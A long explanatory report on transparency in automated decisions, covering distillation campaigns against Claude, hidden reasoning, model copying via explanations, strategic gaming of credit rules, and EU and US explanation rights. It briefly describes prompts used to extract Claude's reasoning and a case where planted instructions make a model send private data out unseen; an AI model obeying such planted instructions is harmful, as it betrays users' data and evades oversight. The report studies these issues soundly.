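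Two of the campaigns sought reasoning text. DeepSeek's prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind that answer and write it out step by step. Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Even if a company hides the original chain of thought, a rival can therefore get something similar by asking the model to explain its answers, as a student would.

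Outsiders cannot fully check the evidence behind Anthropic's findings, such as network addresses, payment methods and account records. Anthropic also used the case to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Fortune (2026) described a dispute over what counts as theft and what is standard industry practice.

Later evidence came from outside the American companies. In *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output to train Chinese ones. The practice saves money, but Guyot (2026) notes in *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude* that it does not make up for a shortage of computing power.

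### What a summary leaves out

A language model's full reasoning can show users where an answer went wrong. If the lender's model has read a cancelled debt as an outstanding one, the mistake may appear halfway through the reasoning but not in a two-line summary. One developer could not work out why OpenAI's o3-mini kept failing at part of a task. The developer gave the same task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which showed its reasoning, and quickly saw that o3-mini had left too little room to work through the steps.

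Developers also pay for reasoning they cannot read, because AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, and count the tokens in the hidden reasoning. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* points out that when o1 came out, developers did not receive even the summary that ordinary users saw. They could not tell whether the model had used the tokens for useful work or repeated itself.

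Hidden reasoning also makes software harder to build. A program that uses a model over several steps works better if the model can refer back to its earlier reasoning, but a developer who never receives that reasoning can't send it back. OpenAI offered a new interface that deals with this. Goedecke accepts that OpenAI may keep the model's reasoning secret, but objects that it promoted the interface as simpler and more flexible when the real purpose was to work around the secrecy.

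Relying on a summary of a model's reasoning also creates a security risk. Many models can now search the web or run programs while they reason. If instructions planted in a document made a model send private data elsewhere, the summary might leave that step out.

Auditors may lose the most when a company shows outsiders only summaries of its model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than watching its actions and outputs alone. Even if the full text does not always match how the model reached its answer, it contains warnings that outside auditors will miss. The company has that text, so outsiders must rely on the company to look for problems and report them.

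### Defences and what they cost

A lender can make its counterfactuals less precise by rounding them, but careless rounding produces bad advice. In the opening example, rounding £22,000 and £14,000 to the nearest £5,000 gives an income of £20,000 and a debt of £15,000. That record scores 2.5, so the lender would refuse it. The lender has to round in the safe direction, to £25,000 and £10,000. It would approve that record, and a copier who applied the earlier calculation to these figures would get the weights wrong. But the applicant would aim to earn £3,000 more and owe £4,000 less than necessary. A copier could still get closer to the true line by combining many rounded answers.

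Adding random noise has a similar drawback and may do little to prevent copying. Oksuz and colleagues cite an experiment in which altering the explanations changed the accuracy of the copies by at most 0.65 percentage points. Counterfactuals generated with differential privacy worked better, reducing copying to nearly the level expected without counterfactuals while keeping some of their value as advice. Training the model itself with differential privacy protects the people in the training data but leaves the finished model open to copying.

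The lender might instead choose counterfactuals that lie well inside the approved region. Dissanayake and Dutta compared several types on home-equity credit data, using 200 queries for each. The nearest counterfactuals gave a copy with 96% fidelity. One method designed to produce realistic records reduced this to 82%, but fidelity returned to 96% when the explanations were records of real approved applicants. Realism alone therefore seems a poor guide to the risk, although Aïvodji and colleagues had expected more realistic explanations to leak more about the model.

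Offering one counterfactual instead of several also slows a copier down, but it leaves the applicant with less choice.

Query limits work best against attacks that need thousands of queries. They don't protect the two-input rule, because a single refusal reveals it. Aïvodji and colleagues also point out that their attack needs only a few hundred queries, which can look like ordinary requests and be spread over many accounts. Limits probably work better for a lender that explains only real applications from people whose identity it has checked than for a website where anyone can try out figures.

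Companies can also give the model a watermark, a hidden pattern that survives in copies and helps the owner recognise them. This deters someone who plans to sell access to a copy, but does little to stop someone who keeps it for private use.

Language model companies rely on showing summaries of a model's reasoning and on detecting unusual use. Anthropic says it looks for coordinated accounts and for prompts meant to extract reasoning, shares what it learns with other companies, and is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training rivals. It has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters had often exploited. These checks also burden honest students and researchers. Detection is difficult because each prompt can look harmless on its own. For example, a request for complete and transparent reasoning is suspicious only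 when many accounts send versions of it tens of thousands of times.

### Copying without explanations

A copier can often approximate a model without any explanation. Otto and colleagues cite an older result by Lowd and Meek, who showed that yes-or-no answers are enough to approximate a weighted-sum rule as closely as the copier likes. Each extra digit of accuracy takes only a fixed number of further queries. Milli and colleagues show that a copier can also estimate a gradient without being given it, by changing each input slightly and watching the output, which takes about one extra query per input. In some attacks that Oksuz and colleagues review, copiers who produced their own explanations in a similar way kept part of the advantage, so switching off the official explanations would not have stopped them.

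The objection is stronger still for language models, because their answers are valuable training material. MiniMax, which accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges that Anthropic reported, sought to copy Claude's abilities in coding and using software tools. Hiding Claude's reasoning would not have kept the resulting code from MiniMax. Rivals may not even need an account, because they can buy other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that companies may be able to stop direct attacks fairly easily but have no good answer to rivals who buy conversations.

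Still, explanations change how many queries it takes to copy a model, which can matter because a lender might well notice 1,000 strange applications but miss ten. In Milli and colleagues' main experiments, gradients saved the most queries on the simplest models, which are usually also the easiest to explain. A lender that uses a weighted sum and gives exact counterfactuals should assume that anyone who wants to can work out its rule.

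## Do people game a system once they know how it decides?

People do game decision systems when they know the rule, but field studies in Colombia and Kenya only partly support keeping rules secret. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that considers how many books an applicant's parents own, because that number predicts success at school. Parents who find this out can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. The number then predicts success much less well than it did in the data the school learned from. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it.

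### Setting a rule that expects gaming

Hardt and colleagues model the situation, which they call strategic classification, as a game with two moves. First, the institution publishes a rule *f* that gives each possible record either +1 (accept) or −1 (refuse). Each applicant then decides whether to change their record from *x* to some other record *y*, at a cost *c(x, y)*. Going from refusal to acceptance is a gain of 2, so a refused applicant makes the change if some accepted record costs less than 2 to reach. Write Δ(*x*) for the record the applicant ends up with and *h(x)* for the correct decision about their original record. The institution chooses *f* to maximise

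Pr[*f*(Δ(*x*)) = *h(x)*],

the share of applicants it judges correctly after they have responded. Because it moves first, it can plan for the response.

In this invented example, a lender looks only at an applicant's savings on the day they apply. Applicants with at least £5,000 of their own repay their loans, and the rest default. There are 200 applicants in each £1,000 band of savings up to £10,000. Half the applicants in each band have relatives who will lend them up to £2,000 for a day at almost no cost, and the other half cannot raise their balance. Each default costs the lender £4,000, and each refused applicant who would have repaid costs it £1,000 in lost profit.

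| Minimum balance | Defaulters approved | Good applicants refused | Cost to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | 200 | 0 | £800,000 |
| £6,000 | 100 | 100 | £500,000 |
| £7,000 | 0 | 200 | £200,000 |
| £8,000 | 0 | 400 | £400,000 |

The lender does best with a minimum of £7,000, which keeps out everyone who would default. It also refuses 200 good applicants who have between £5,000 and £7,000 of their own and no relatives to help them. Another 200 good applicants with the same savings get loans only by borrowing from relatives for a day to look richer than they are. If members of a protected group are less likely to have relatives with spare cash, the lender will refuse more of them under the higher minimum, even though the rule never mentions the group.

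The harm comes from the difference between the two halves. If everyone could borrow £2,000 for a day, a £7,000 minimum would lead to no mistakes.

Hardt and colleagues studied cases where each record has a level of difficulty, moving to a harder record takes effort equal to the difference, and moving to an easier one takes none. An applicant can then swap one record for an equally hard one without effort, so the institution gains nothing by accepting one and refusing the other. They found that the best rule is to accept every record above a certain difficulty, and that the institution can estimate the right cut-off from past cases. They tested this method on 7,076 posts, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian site where people review local places. In simulations where spammers altered their posts to avoid detection, the method beat a standard classifier even when there was little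 gaming and the assumptions about effort were partly wrong.

Hardt and colleagues proved that, with other kinds of cost, no efficient method can always find a rule nearly as good as the best one, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result, under a similar assumption, to finding a rule that only has to be better than similar rules.

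### Gaming and improvement

Hardt and colleagues judge every decision against the applicant's original record, so their model treats any change as gaming. This makes sense when an applicant borrows money from a relative for a day, but less sense when an applicant pays off a debt and becomes more likely to repay a new loan.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked when an institution can encourage the kind of effort it wants. It cannot do so if people can get better measurements by shifting that effort to something else, because any reward for the wanted effort then rewards the unwanted kind even more.

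For example, an hour of careful budgeting might cut the debt a lender can see by £20, while an hour spent moving debt to an account the lender can't see cuts it by £200. If the lender rewards only lower visible debt, an hour of hiding debt earns ten times as much as an hour of budgeting, however large the reward per pound. Suppose the lender also looks at monthly spending, which an hour of budgeting cuts by £20 and an hour of hiding debt leaves unchanged. If the rule gives *w* points for each pound cut from visible debt and *v* points for each pound cut from spending, an hour of budgeting earns 20*w* + 20*v* points and an hour of hiding debt earns 200*w*. Budgeting earns more if *v* is more than nine times *w*. The lender could publish that rule and get better borrowers as a result, as long as people can't easily fake their spending too.

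People are tempted to game a feature that only correlates with the outcome, such as books in the attic, if it is easy to change. Disclosing a feature that helps cause the outcome, such as debt, can encourage people to improve, but only where real improvement is easier than faking it. A record of late payments is hard to change except by paying on time from now on, so disclosing that it matters does little harm.

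Answers that nobody checks are especially easy to game. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study in Indonesia in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey so that they would look poorer.

People also need to understand a rule to respond to it sensibly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) models applicants who know only part of the rule, or who do not fully understand how changing one feature affects another. An explanation that shows applicants which changes are useful could therefore encourage them to improve as well as to game the rule.

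### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s Colombia began using a poverty score to decide who could get subsidised health insurance. Interviewers asked families about their housing, schooling, income and utilities, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100 (least poor). Urban families qualified if they scored 47 or less. Some time after July 1997, local officials received the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet.

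Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the records of about 18 million people in urban areas, gathered between 1994 and 2003. From 1998 onwards, the number of people at each score fell abruptly just above the eligibility threshold of 47. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had no reason to lie about their poverty, showed no such drop. Camacho and Conover also scored about 16 billion possible combinations of answers, and the results were spread smoothly across the threshold, so the formula did not create the drop either.

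They then searched for families in the same municipality and month whose answers were almost identical, and found about 415,000 people with suspicious records. Of these, 97% scored below 47, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. On a single day, one municipality recorded about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods with a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Recalculating the scores from the recorded answers usually gave the official result, so whoever lowered the scores had mostly done it by changing the answers rather than the scores themselves.

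Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of around 7% of the health and social security budget. Every municipality had the formula, so there was no comparison group and the link to disclosure depends on timing. But a recession or a shift towards poorer neighbourhoods would not produce a sudden break in the scores at exactly 47.

Much of the evidence points to local politicians rather than applicants. The break was larger where mayoral elections were close and extra votes from newly eligible families therefore mattered more. Some families reportedly hid possessions or borrowed children for the interview, but that would not explain 45,000 matching records. Keeping the formula from the public while giving it to the officials who handled the answers would probably have prevented little of this.

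Politicians were using the system even before they had the formula. Many people believed at first that an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews jumped before the mayoral elections of 1994 and 1997. The government changed the questionnaire for its second poverty census, which began in 2003, and kept the new formula secret. But Camacho and Conover cite a study by Bottia and colleagues that found manipulation by individuals in that census too. Local scrutiny may have helped more than secrecy. The break at 47 was somewhat smaller in municipalities with more community organisations and higher newspaper circulation, although these places may have differed in other ways.

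### A test of disclosure in Kenya

A randomised experiment measures the harm from disclosure more clearly. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, similar to the apps that lenders in Kenya use to set credit limits. The researchers could not legally make loans, so they paid people according to what the app predicted about them. A typical weekly message offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app predicted that the person had a high income.

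Some participants saw only the goal and the reward. Others also saw the formula, including how much each call or text would add or subtract, and a calculator for trying different numbers. The team also compared standard rules, which used whatever had best predicted the trait when nobody had a reason to change their behaviour, with rules that accounted for the changes people would make.

To build the second kind, the researchers first paid people to change one behaviour at a time and used the results to estimate a number *c* for each behaviour, which is higher when the behaviour is harder to change. In their model, if a rule pays β for each extra unit of a behaviour, a person moves from their natural level *x* to *x* + β/*c*. The standard rule for income subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call. Since *c* was 0.035 for texts and 0.48 for calls,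 a typical person would send about 11 fewer texts a week and make about one more call. The redesigned rule therefore cut the penalty for sending a text to 0.107 cents and left the reward for a call almost unchanged, at 0.542 cents.

Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change their behaviour about twice as easily as someone at the 10th. If everyone had cut their texts by 11, the rule could have added 11 back. These differences make it hard to tell who has the trait and who is good at faking it, as with the borrowed savings.

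The researchers measured how far the payments were from what each person should have received. The typical error was $3.78 when the standard rules were hidden and $4.64 when they were disclosed, an increase of 23%. With the redesigned rules, the error after disclosure was $4.13, which is 9.3% more than for the hidden standard rules. The redesigned rules also did slightly better when hidden, with an error of $3.71, so disclosing them raised their own error by about 11%. These estimates are imprecise. The standard errors imply a range of roughly 11% to 35% for the 23% increase and 1% to 18% for the 9.3% increase.

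People who did not see the formula often guessed wrong. About 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction the formula penalised. Among those who saw it, 75% of the estimated changes were in the rewarded direction, though most of these estimates were too imprecise to be conclusive on their own.

These figures may not carry over to a real lender. The rewards were small, and nobody risked losing access to credit or being charged with fraud. The rules were also weak, since phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income. A full formula with a calculator reveals much more than a refusal letter with one counterfactual, so an ordinary explanation should lead to less gaming than in the experiment.

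Björkegren and colleagues note that many companies instead keep the rule secret and retrain it when behaviour changes. They designed a simulation to show how badly this can fail. A standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining cut the error to about 1,500, but people responded to the new rule too, and the next retraining brought the error back to about 4,200. Each new rule rewarded whatever behaviour people had just stopped faking. A rule that anticipated people's responses had an error of about 7.

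### When secrecy backfires

Secrecy also fails when people with enough at stake work out the rule for themselves. Björkegren and colleagues recount a 2015 news report about a man who spent several months testing a phone-based lender with 30 SIM cards. Once he understood what it approved, he took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. Companies also spend many millions of dollars a year adjusting their websites to rank higher in search results, although search engines do not publish their full ranking rules. In both cases, secrecy is a bigger obstacle for an ordinary person than for someone with the time and money to experiment.

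Hiding a rule can make the institution's own decisions less accurate. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) define the "price of opacity" as the institution's error rate when applicants have to guess the rule, minus its error rate when they know it. They prove that this difference is positive in several cases where the rule is a simple threshold.

In the savings example, the lender sets its minimum at £7,000 because it expects people to top up their balances. Suppose it keeps this figure secret and applicants believe the minimum is £6,000. Good applicants who have £5,000 to £6,000 and can get help from relatives top up only to £6,000, and those with £6,000 to £7,000 don't top up because they think they already qualify. The lender refuses both groups, so it loses another 200 good applicants and its costs double to £400,000. If applicants believe the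 minimum is £8,000, those with less than £6,000 give up, and the lender loses another 100 good applicants instead of 200.

Secrecy would work much better for a lender that kept the £5,000 minimum. If nobody guessed that savings mattered, nobody would top up, and the lender would make no mistakes. So the benefit of hiding a rule depends partly on whether the institution designed it to allow for people changing their behaviour in response. In Kenya, however, even the redesigned rules did better when hidden than when disclosed, so the price of opacity can be positive but shouldn't be expected to be.

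The institution's error rate is also only one way to judge the outcome. Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The algorithm game*, consider how gaming, and institutions' efforts to counter it, affect accuracy, the distribution of benefits, efficiency and people's autonomy. Drawing on examples that include credit scoring, job markets and criminal investigation, they conclude that the law promotes some of this behaviour and discourages the rest, with mixed effects. The £7,000 minimum protects the lender from defaults, but it excludes good applicants who fall short and have no relatives to borrow from. Those who do have such relatives go to some trouble to borrow the money, even though it doesn't affect whether they will repay the loan.

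### When the gaming argument holds

Companies and governments often cite gaming as a reason to withhold how a system works. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue that these blanket claims are overblown, because people can game a system only in a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. They propose looking at how closely the measured features are tied to what the institution wants to know, how easily people can change those features, and whether the changes lead to wrong decisions.

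The Kenyan estimates show how much the difficulty of changing behavior can vary within one system. Sending fewer texts took people almost no effort, while changing the average length of their calls was millions of times harder on the researchers' scale. An institution with such estimates could disclose most of its rule and withhold the few parts that are easy to fake, or give those parts less weight.

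People are also more likely to alter a feature when they stand to gain more. Someone might not change their phone habits for $10 but would for a large loan. An alteration does not always lead to a wrong decision. The applicant with £6,000 of savings who borrows £1,000 for a day gets a loan that they will repay.

Disclosure must also tell people something new before it can help them game a system. If most applicants already know that lenders dislike missed payments, confirming it gives them no new way to cheat. The risk is greater when an explanation reveals an exact threshold or an unexpected warning sign, particularly if people can apply again under another name.

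Finally, an institution that can check what people submit has less need for secrecy. The lender could ask for a year of bank statements or the source of a recent deposit, which would make the one-day loan much less useful. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies the risk of an audit as a tool missing from the theory. But checking costs money and can require collecting more personal data from everyone, including honest applicants.

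## Can a company refuse to explain because its model is a trade secret?

In the European Union, a company cannot refuse to explain an automated decision just by calling its model a trade secret. If it claims that part of the explanation is secret, it must show that part to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the affected person may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union set this rule in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), and national courts must follow its reading of EU law. The United States has no such general rule. Lenders there must give specific reasons for refusing credit, but a state supreme court has allowed judges to consider a secret risk score when sentencing someone.

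EU law treats information as a trade secret if people in the field do not generally know it, it is valuable because they don't, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A credit-scoring formula can meet all these conditions. It is harder to decide what should happen when a trade secret conflicts with someone's right to an explanation.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Austrian case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the judgment calls CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough.

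CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about how it had reached this result. The company had already given her a score and told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company, because CK could not work out from these details how the company had arrived at its prediction, and the company had not properly explained why it could say no more.

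After CK won, Dun & Bradstreet still gave her no explanation, and the Vienna city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK then went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which found strong signs that the company's account was wrong. The information the company had given CK showed that she had very good credit standing, but the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

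The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said CK would need the personal data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the company would also have to list scores it had calculated with the same rule during the six months before and after hers. That could reveal other people's data, so the court had to consider their privacy as well as the company's secrets. In February 2022 it asked the CJEU what EU law required.

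### What the explanation has to contain

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, partly because the regulation uses the word "explanation" only in its introductory recitals. The CJEU held that the article does give people this right. The GDPR also lets people contest such decisions, and they cannot do that effectively without understanding the reasons.

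A company must therefore explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. The person must be able to tell which of their data the company used. The company cannot refuse to explain because its model is complex.

Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not follow them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed with different personal data, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The lender in this report's example might write that it used the applicant's income, debts and payment record, that missed payments counted most against the applicant, and that it would have approved the loan with debts below £9,000. This is far more useful than a statement that some data had equal weighting, and it does not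 disclose the formula.

The Court avoided part of the conflict with trade secrecy by asking for an explanation simpler than the formula. The conflict remains for very simple models, because even one exact counterfactual can reveal them.

An explanation that a person can understand may still be false. The Vienna court's expert wanted CK to be able to check the calculation herself. The CJEU did not require the company to give her everything on the expert's list, but it held that she was entitled to see the profile the company had produced for the phone operator. If that profile differed from the one she had received, the company also had to explain why.

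### Who gets to see the secret

As a rule, Austrian law excluded access to personal data when access would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. Trade secrets can limit what a person sees, but a country cannot decide the outcome in advance for every case. A company should not withhold all information to protect a secret.

The company must instead give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the person's rights against the company's and may order full or partial disclosure. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data. A court could, for example, compare CK's score with other customers' scores without showing her their records. This is a form of closed review, in which a court, regulator or auditor examines secret material without showing it to the affected person.

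The judgment leaves a lot to the authorities and courts that do the weighing. It does not specify how much harm to a business would justify withholding a particular weight or threshold, or set out a detailed procedure for a company that receives thousands of requests. If companies submit disputed material only after someone complains, people who accept the first answer may get less than they are legally entitled to. Complaints can also take years to resolve. CK won her first court case in 2019, but when the CJEU sent its answer back to Vienna in 2025, what she should receive was still undecided.

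### SCHUFA wins its appeals but not its argument

The German cases concern SCHUFA, a credit bureau whose scores help determine whether people get loans, mobile phone contracts and flats. SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people, which is nearly the whole adult population according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, Germany's federation of consumer organisations.

In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled under an earlier data protection law that SCHUFA could keep its score formula secret. According to Blasek (2025), people typically received plenty of general information and a rough description of the method, such as "logistic regression", but were not told which individual details counted or how much weight each had.

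SCHUFA could also say that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. According to Hubrig's (2026) commentary on the German judgments, *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, this leaves customers going back and forth, because the bank refers them to SCHUFA. The CJEU weakened SCHUFA's defence in December 2023, when it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it.

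Four people then took SCHUFA to court over letters it had sent them in 2023. The letters listed the data SCHUFA stored about them, the scores it had sent to companies over the previous 12 months, and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past payment defaults, recent credit activity, the amount of credit in use and the length of credit history. The claimants wanted SCHUFA to explain how the underlying method worked and to pay the legal costs they had run up before going to court (Schebitz, 2026, *SCHUFA-Auskunft*).

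The Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to provide more information. On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice overturned those orders and sent all four cases (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25) back to Dresden. Hesse (2026) notes in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* that SCHUFA therefore does not have to provide more information for now.

The court held that SCHUFA owes this kind of explanation only if the score played a decisive part in a decision with serious consequences, such as a refused contract. According to Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, the affected person has to prove the connection, but the court made this fairly easy. If a company refused someone a contract soon after receiving their score from SCHUFA, the court presumes that the score was decisive.

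The presumption removes a serious obstacle for the person scored. In June 2025 the OLG Nürnberg (2025), a higher regional court, had put the burden of proof on that person. It reasoned that the credit bureau had no duty to help establish the facts, because the bureau could not see how its customers made their decisions either. That lack of information now disadvantages SCHUFA, which will probably need evidence from the bank to rebut the presumption.

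In its written reasons, the court also rejected SCHUFA's general claim to secrecy. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that if a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and weighed those ratings against one another. It cannot refuse just by calling the method a business secret. The court found the 2023 letters inadequate, even though they gave a separate rating for each data type. Dresden must now decide whether each score was decisive and how much detail SCHUFA must provide. The claimants must also rewrite two parts of their requests that the court found too vague.

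Rijo reports that the court also questioned whether the right to an explanation covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. This could matter to many people who ask SCHUFA for information, because those who ask about the base score may be asking about a number that no bank ever used. Blasek gives an example of someone with a base score of 99.62% and separate scores for different industries: 9955 for banks, 9947 for cooperative banks and 9988 for mail-order and online shops. CK had a similar problem, since the favourable result she received was not the one behind the refusal.

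### Critics and SCHUFA disagree about the result

SCHUFA presented the judgments as a victory. Hubrig welcomes the presumption but objects that people can learn how the scoring works only after it has harmed them. In Hubrig's view, the right to information should let people question a scoring system before it excludes them, and the court has reduced that right to a way of limiting damage afterwards.

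The GDPR gives this objection some support because it requires meaningful information about the logic "at least in those cases" where there is an automated decision, which leaves room for a wider duty. But the CJEU described the right's main purpose as helping people challenge a decision, and there is no decision to challenge before a refusal. People can still ask for their stored data at any time and correct mistakes in it, though they may find it much harder to learn in advance how heavily several recent credit card applications would count against them.

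SCHUFA has changed some of its practice since the 2023 letters, introducing a new score with 12 published criteria in 2026. On the website of BIIA, a trade association, the company describes its scoring as more transparent and easier to follow. But the consumer federation vzbv examined complaints about whether people can understand the new score, and a parliamentary paper from the Bundestag (2026) includes the criticism that people still depend on assessments they can hardly follow.

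Still, publishing the criteria weakens the argument that SCHUFA must keep its methods completely secret to stay in business. Much of a credit bureau's commercial value probably lies in its data, which a competitor would not get by learning how the bureau weighs each type. The argument is stronger for a company whose main product is an unusual model built from data that others can buy.

### Three EU rights with different gaps

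Other EU laws besides the GDPR are now relevant. The new Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a right to an explanation from the lender, and the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI systems, contains another.

| Right | Who must explain | Which decisions | What the person can ask for | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation that makes the decision, or a credit bureau whose score is decisive | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | The procedure and principles applied to their data | May 2018 |
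| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The lender | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | An explanation, a chance to respond and a human review | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses the AI system | Decisions based on most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if they seriously affect the person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear: 2 August 2026 or 2 December 2027 |

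The Consumer Credit Directive fills an important gap in the GDPR. If a loan officer makes the final decision after seeing an automated score, the GDPR's rule may not apply unless the score was decisive. Under the directive, it is enough that the credit assessment involved automated processing, so the borrower does not have to prove how much the score influenced the decision. The lender must provide the explanation and cannot simply send the borrower to a credit bureau. But the directive covers only consumer credit, so it would probably not apply to CK's monthly phone contract or a tenancy, even if they depended on a credit check.

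Germany has linked its new credit law to a new rule on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which also took effect on 20 November 2026. The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) supported the draft rule's aim of legal certainty but argued that the text did not achieve it, singling out a ban, without exceptions, on the use of address data in scoring. Such a ban addresses a problem that an explanation alone would not solve, because an address can be a proxy for other characteristics.

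Article 86 of the AI Act covers high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment and the assessment of people's creditworthiness, but not systems for detecting financial fraud. A person can ask for clear and meaningful explanations even if a human made the final decision. But Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

The start date of Article 86 is hard to establish. In May 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and postponed many of its rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the general start date and 2 December 2027 as the date for Annex III systems. None of the timeline's seven milestones deals specifically with Article 86. The article is outside the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which supports the earlier date. But a company could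 argue that a right limited to high-risk systems has no effect until the rules that classify them apply. Until a court or an amendment settles this, rejected loan applicants have a firmer basis for a claim under the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive.

### Do companies' explanations meet the standard?

The companies' explanations in the court cases were inadequate. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that certain data were weighted equally, and SCHUFA rated each type of data without explaining how it combined the ratings. A feature attribution would come closer to what the German court described.

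But the CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", so an attribution or chain of thought that doesn't accurately describe that procedure could fail the legal test even if the customer finds it clear.

Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, compared explanation methods with requirements from several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability. They found that each area needed explanations with different properties and that existing methods did not fully meet these needs. The main weaknesses were that the methods may not describe the model correctly and often give no reliable indication of how certain the explanation is. So a company willing to disclose everything may still be unable to give a legally adequate explanation of a very complex model, a problem it would avoid by choosing a simpler one.

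### Reasons for credit and secret scores in the United States

Since the 1970s, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required a lender that refuses a credit application to state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which sets out the detailed rules, the lender must name the main factors, such as missed payments or too many recent applications for credit. It cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

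This entitles rejected applicants to an explanation without having to prove that a score was decisive, which many Europeans have had to do. But the explanation can be very short. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and the lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can therefore comply without revealing any weights. Such a list would probably not satisfy the German court's requirement to explain how SCHUFA weighed different types of data.

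In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. The duty remains in the Act and does not depend on that guidance. In November 2025 the Bureau proposed to narrow Regulation B's rules on discrimination, but the proposal would not change the requirement to give reasons.

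Job applicants have no equally clear federal right to know why an employer rejected them, so some are trying to use other laws. In January 2026, two applicants sued Eightfold, whose software evaluates candidates for large employers, in a California court. They allege that it secretly scored applicants from 0 to 5 on their likely success. They argue that these scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which would give applicants the right to see them and dispute mistakes. Eightfold has said that it uses data that candidates choose to share or that its customers provide.

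The best-known US dispute about a secret scoring method is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before his sentencing, the court received a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. It rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to prison.

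Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighed the factors. Loomis argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information, because he could not test the score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that he could check his questionnaire answers and criminal record, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But the court barred judges from treating a COMPAS score as the deciding factor in a sentence. It also required reports containing the scores to warn, among other things, that the method was secret and that some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders.

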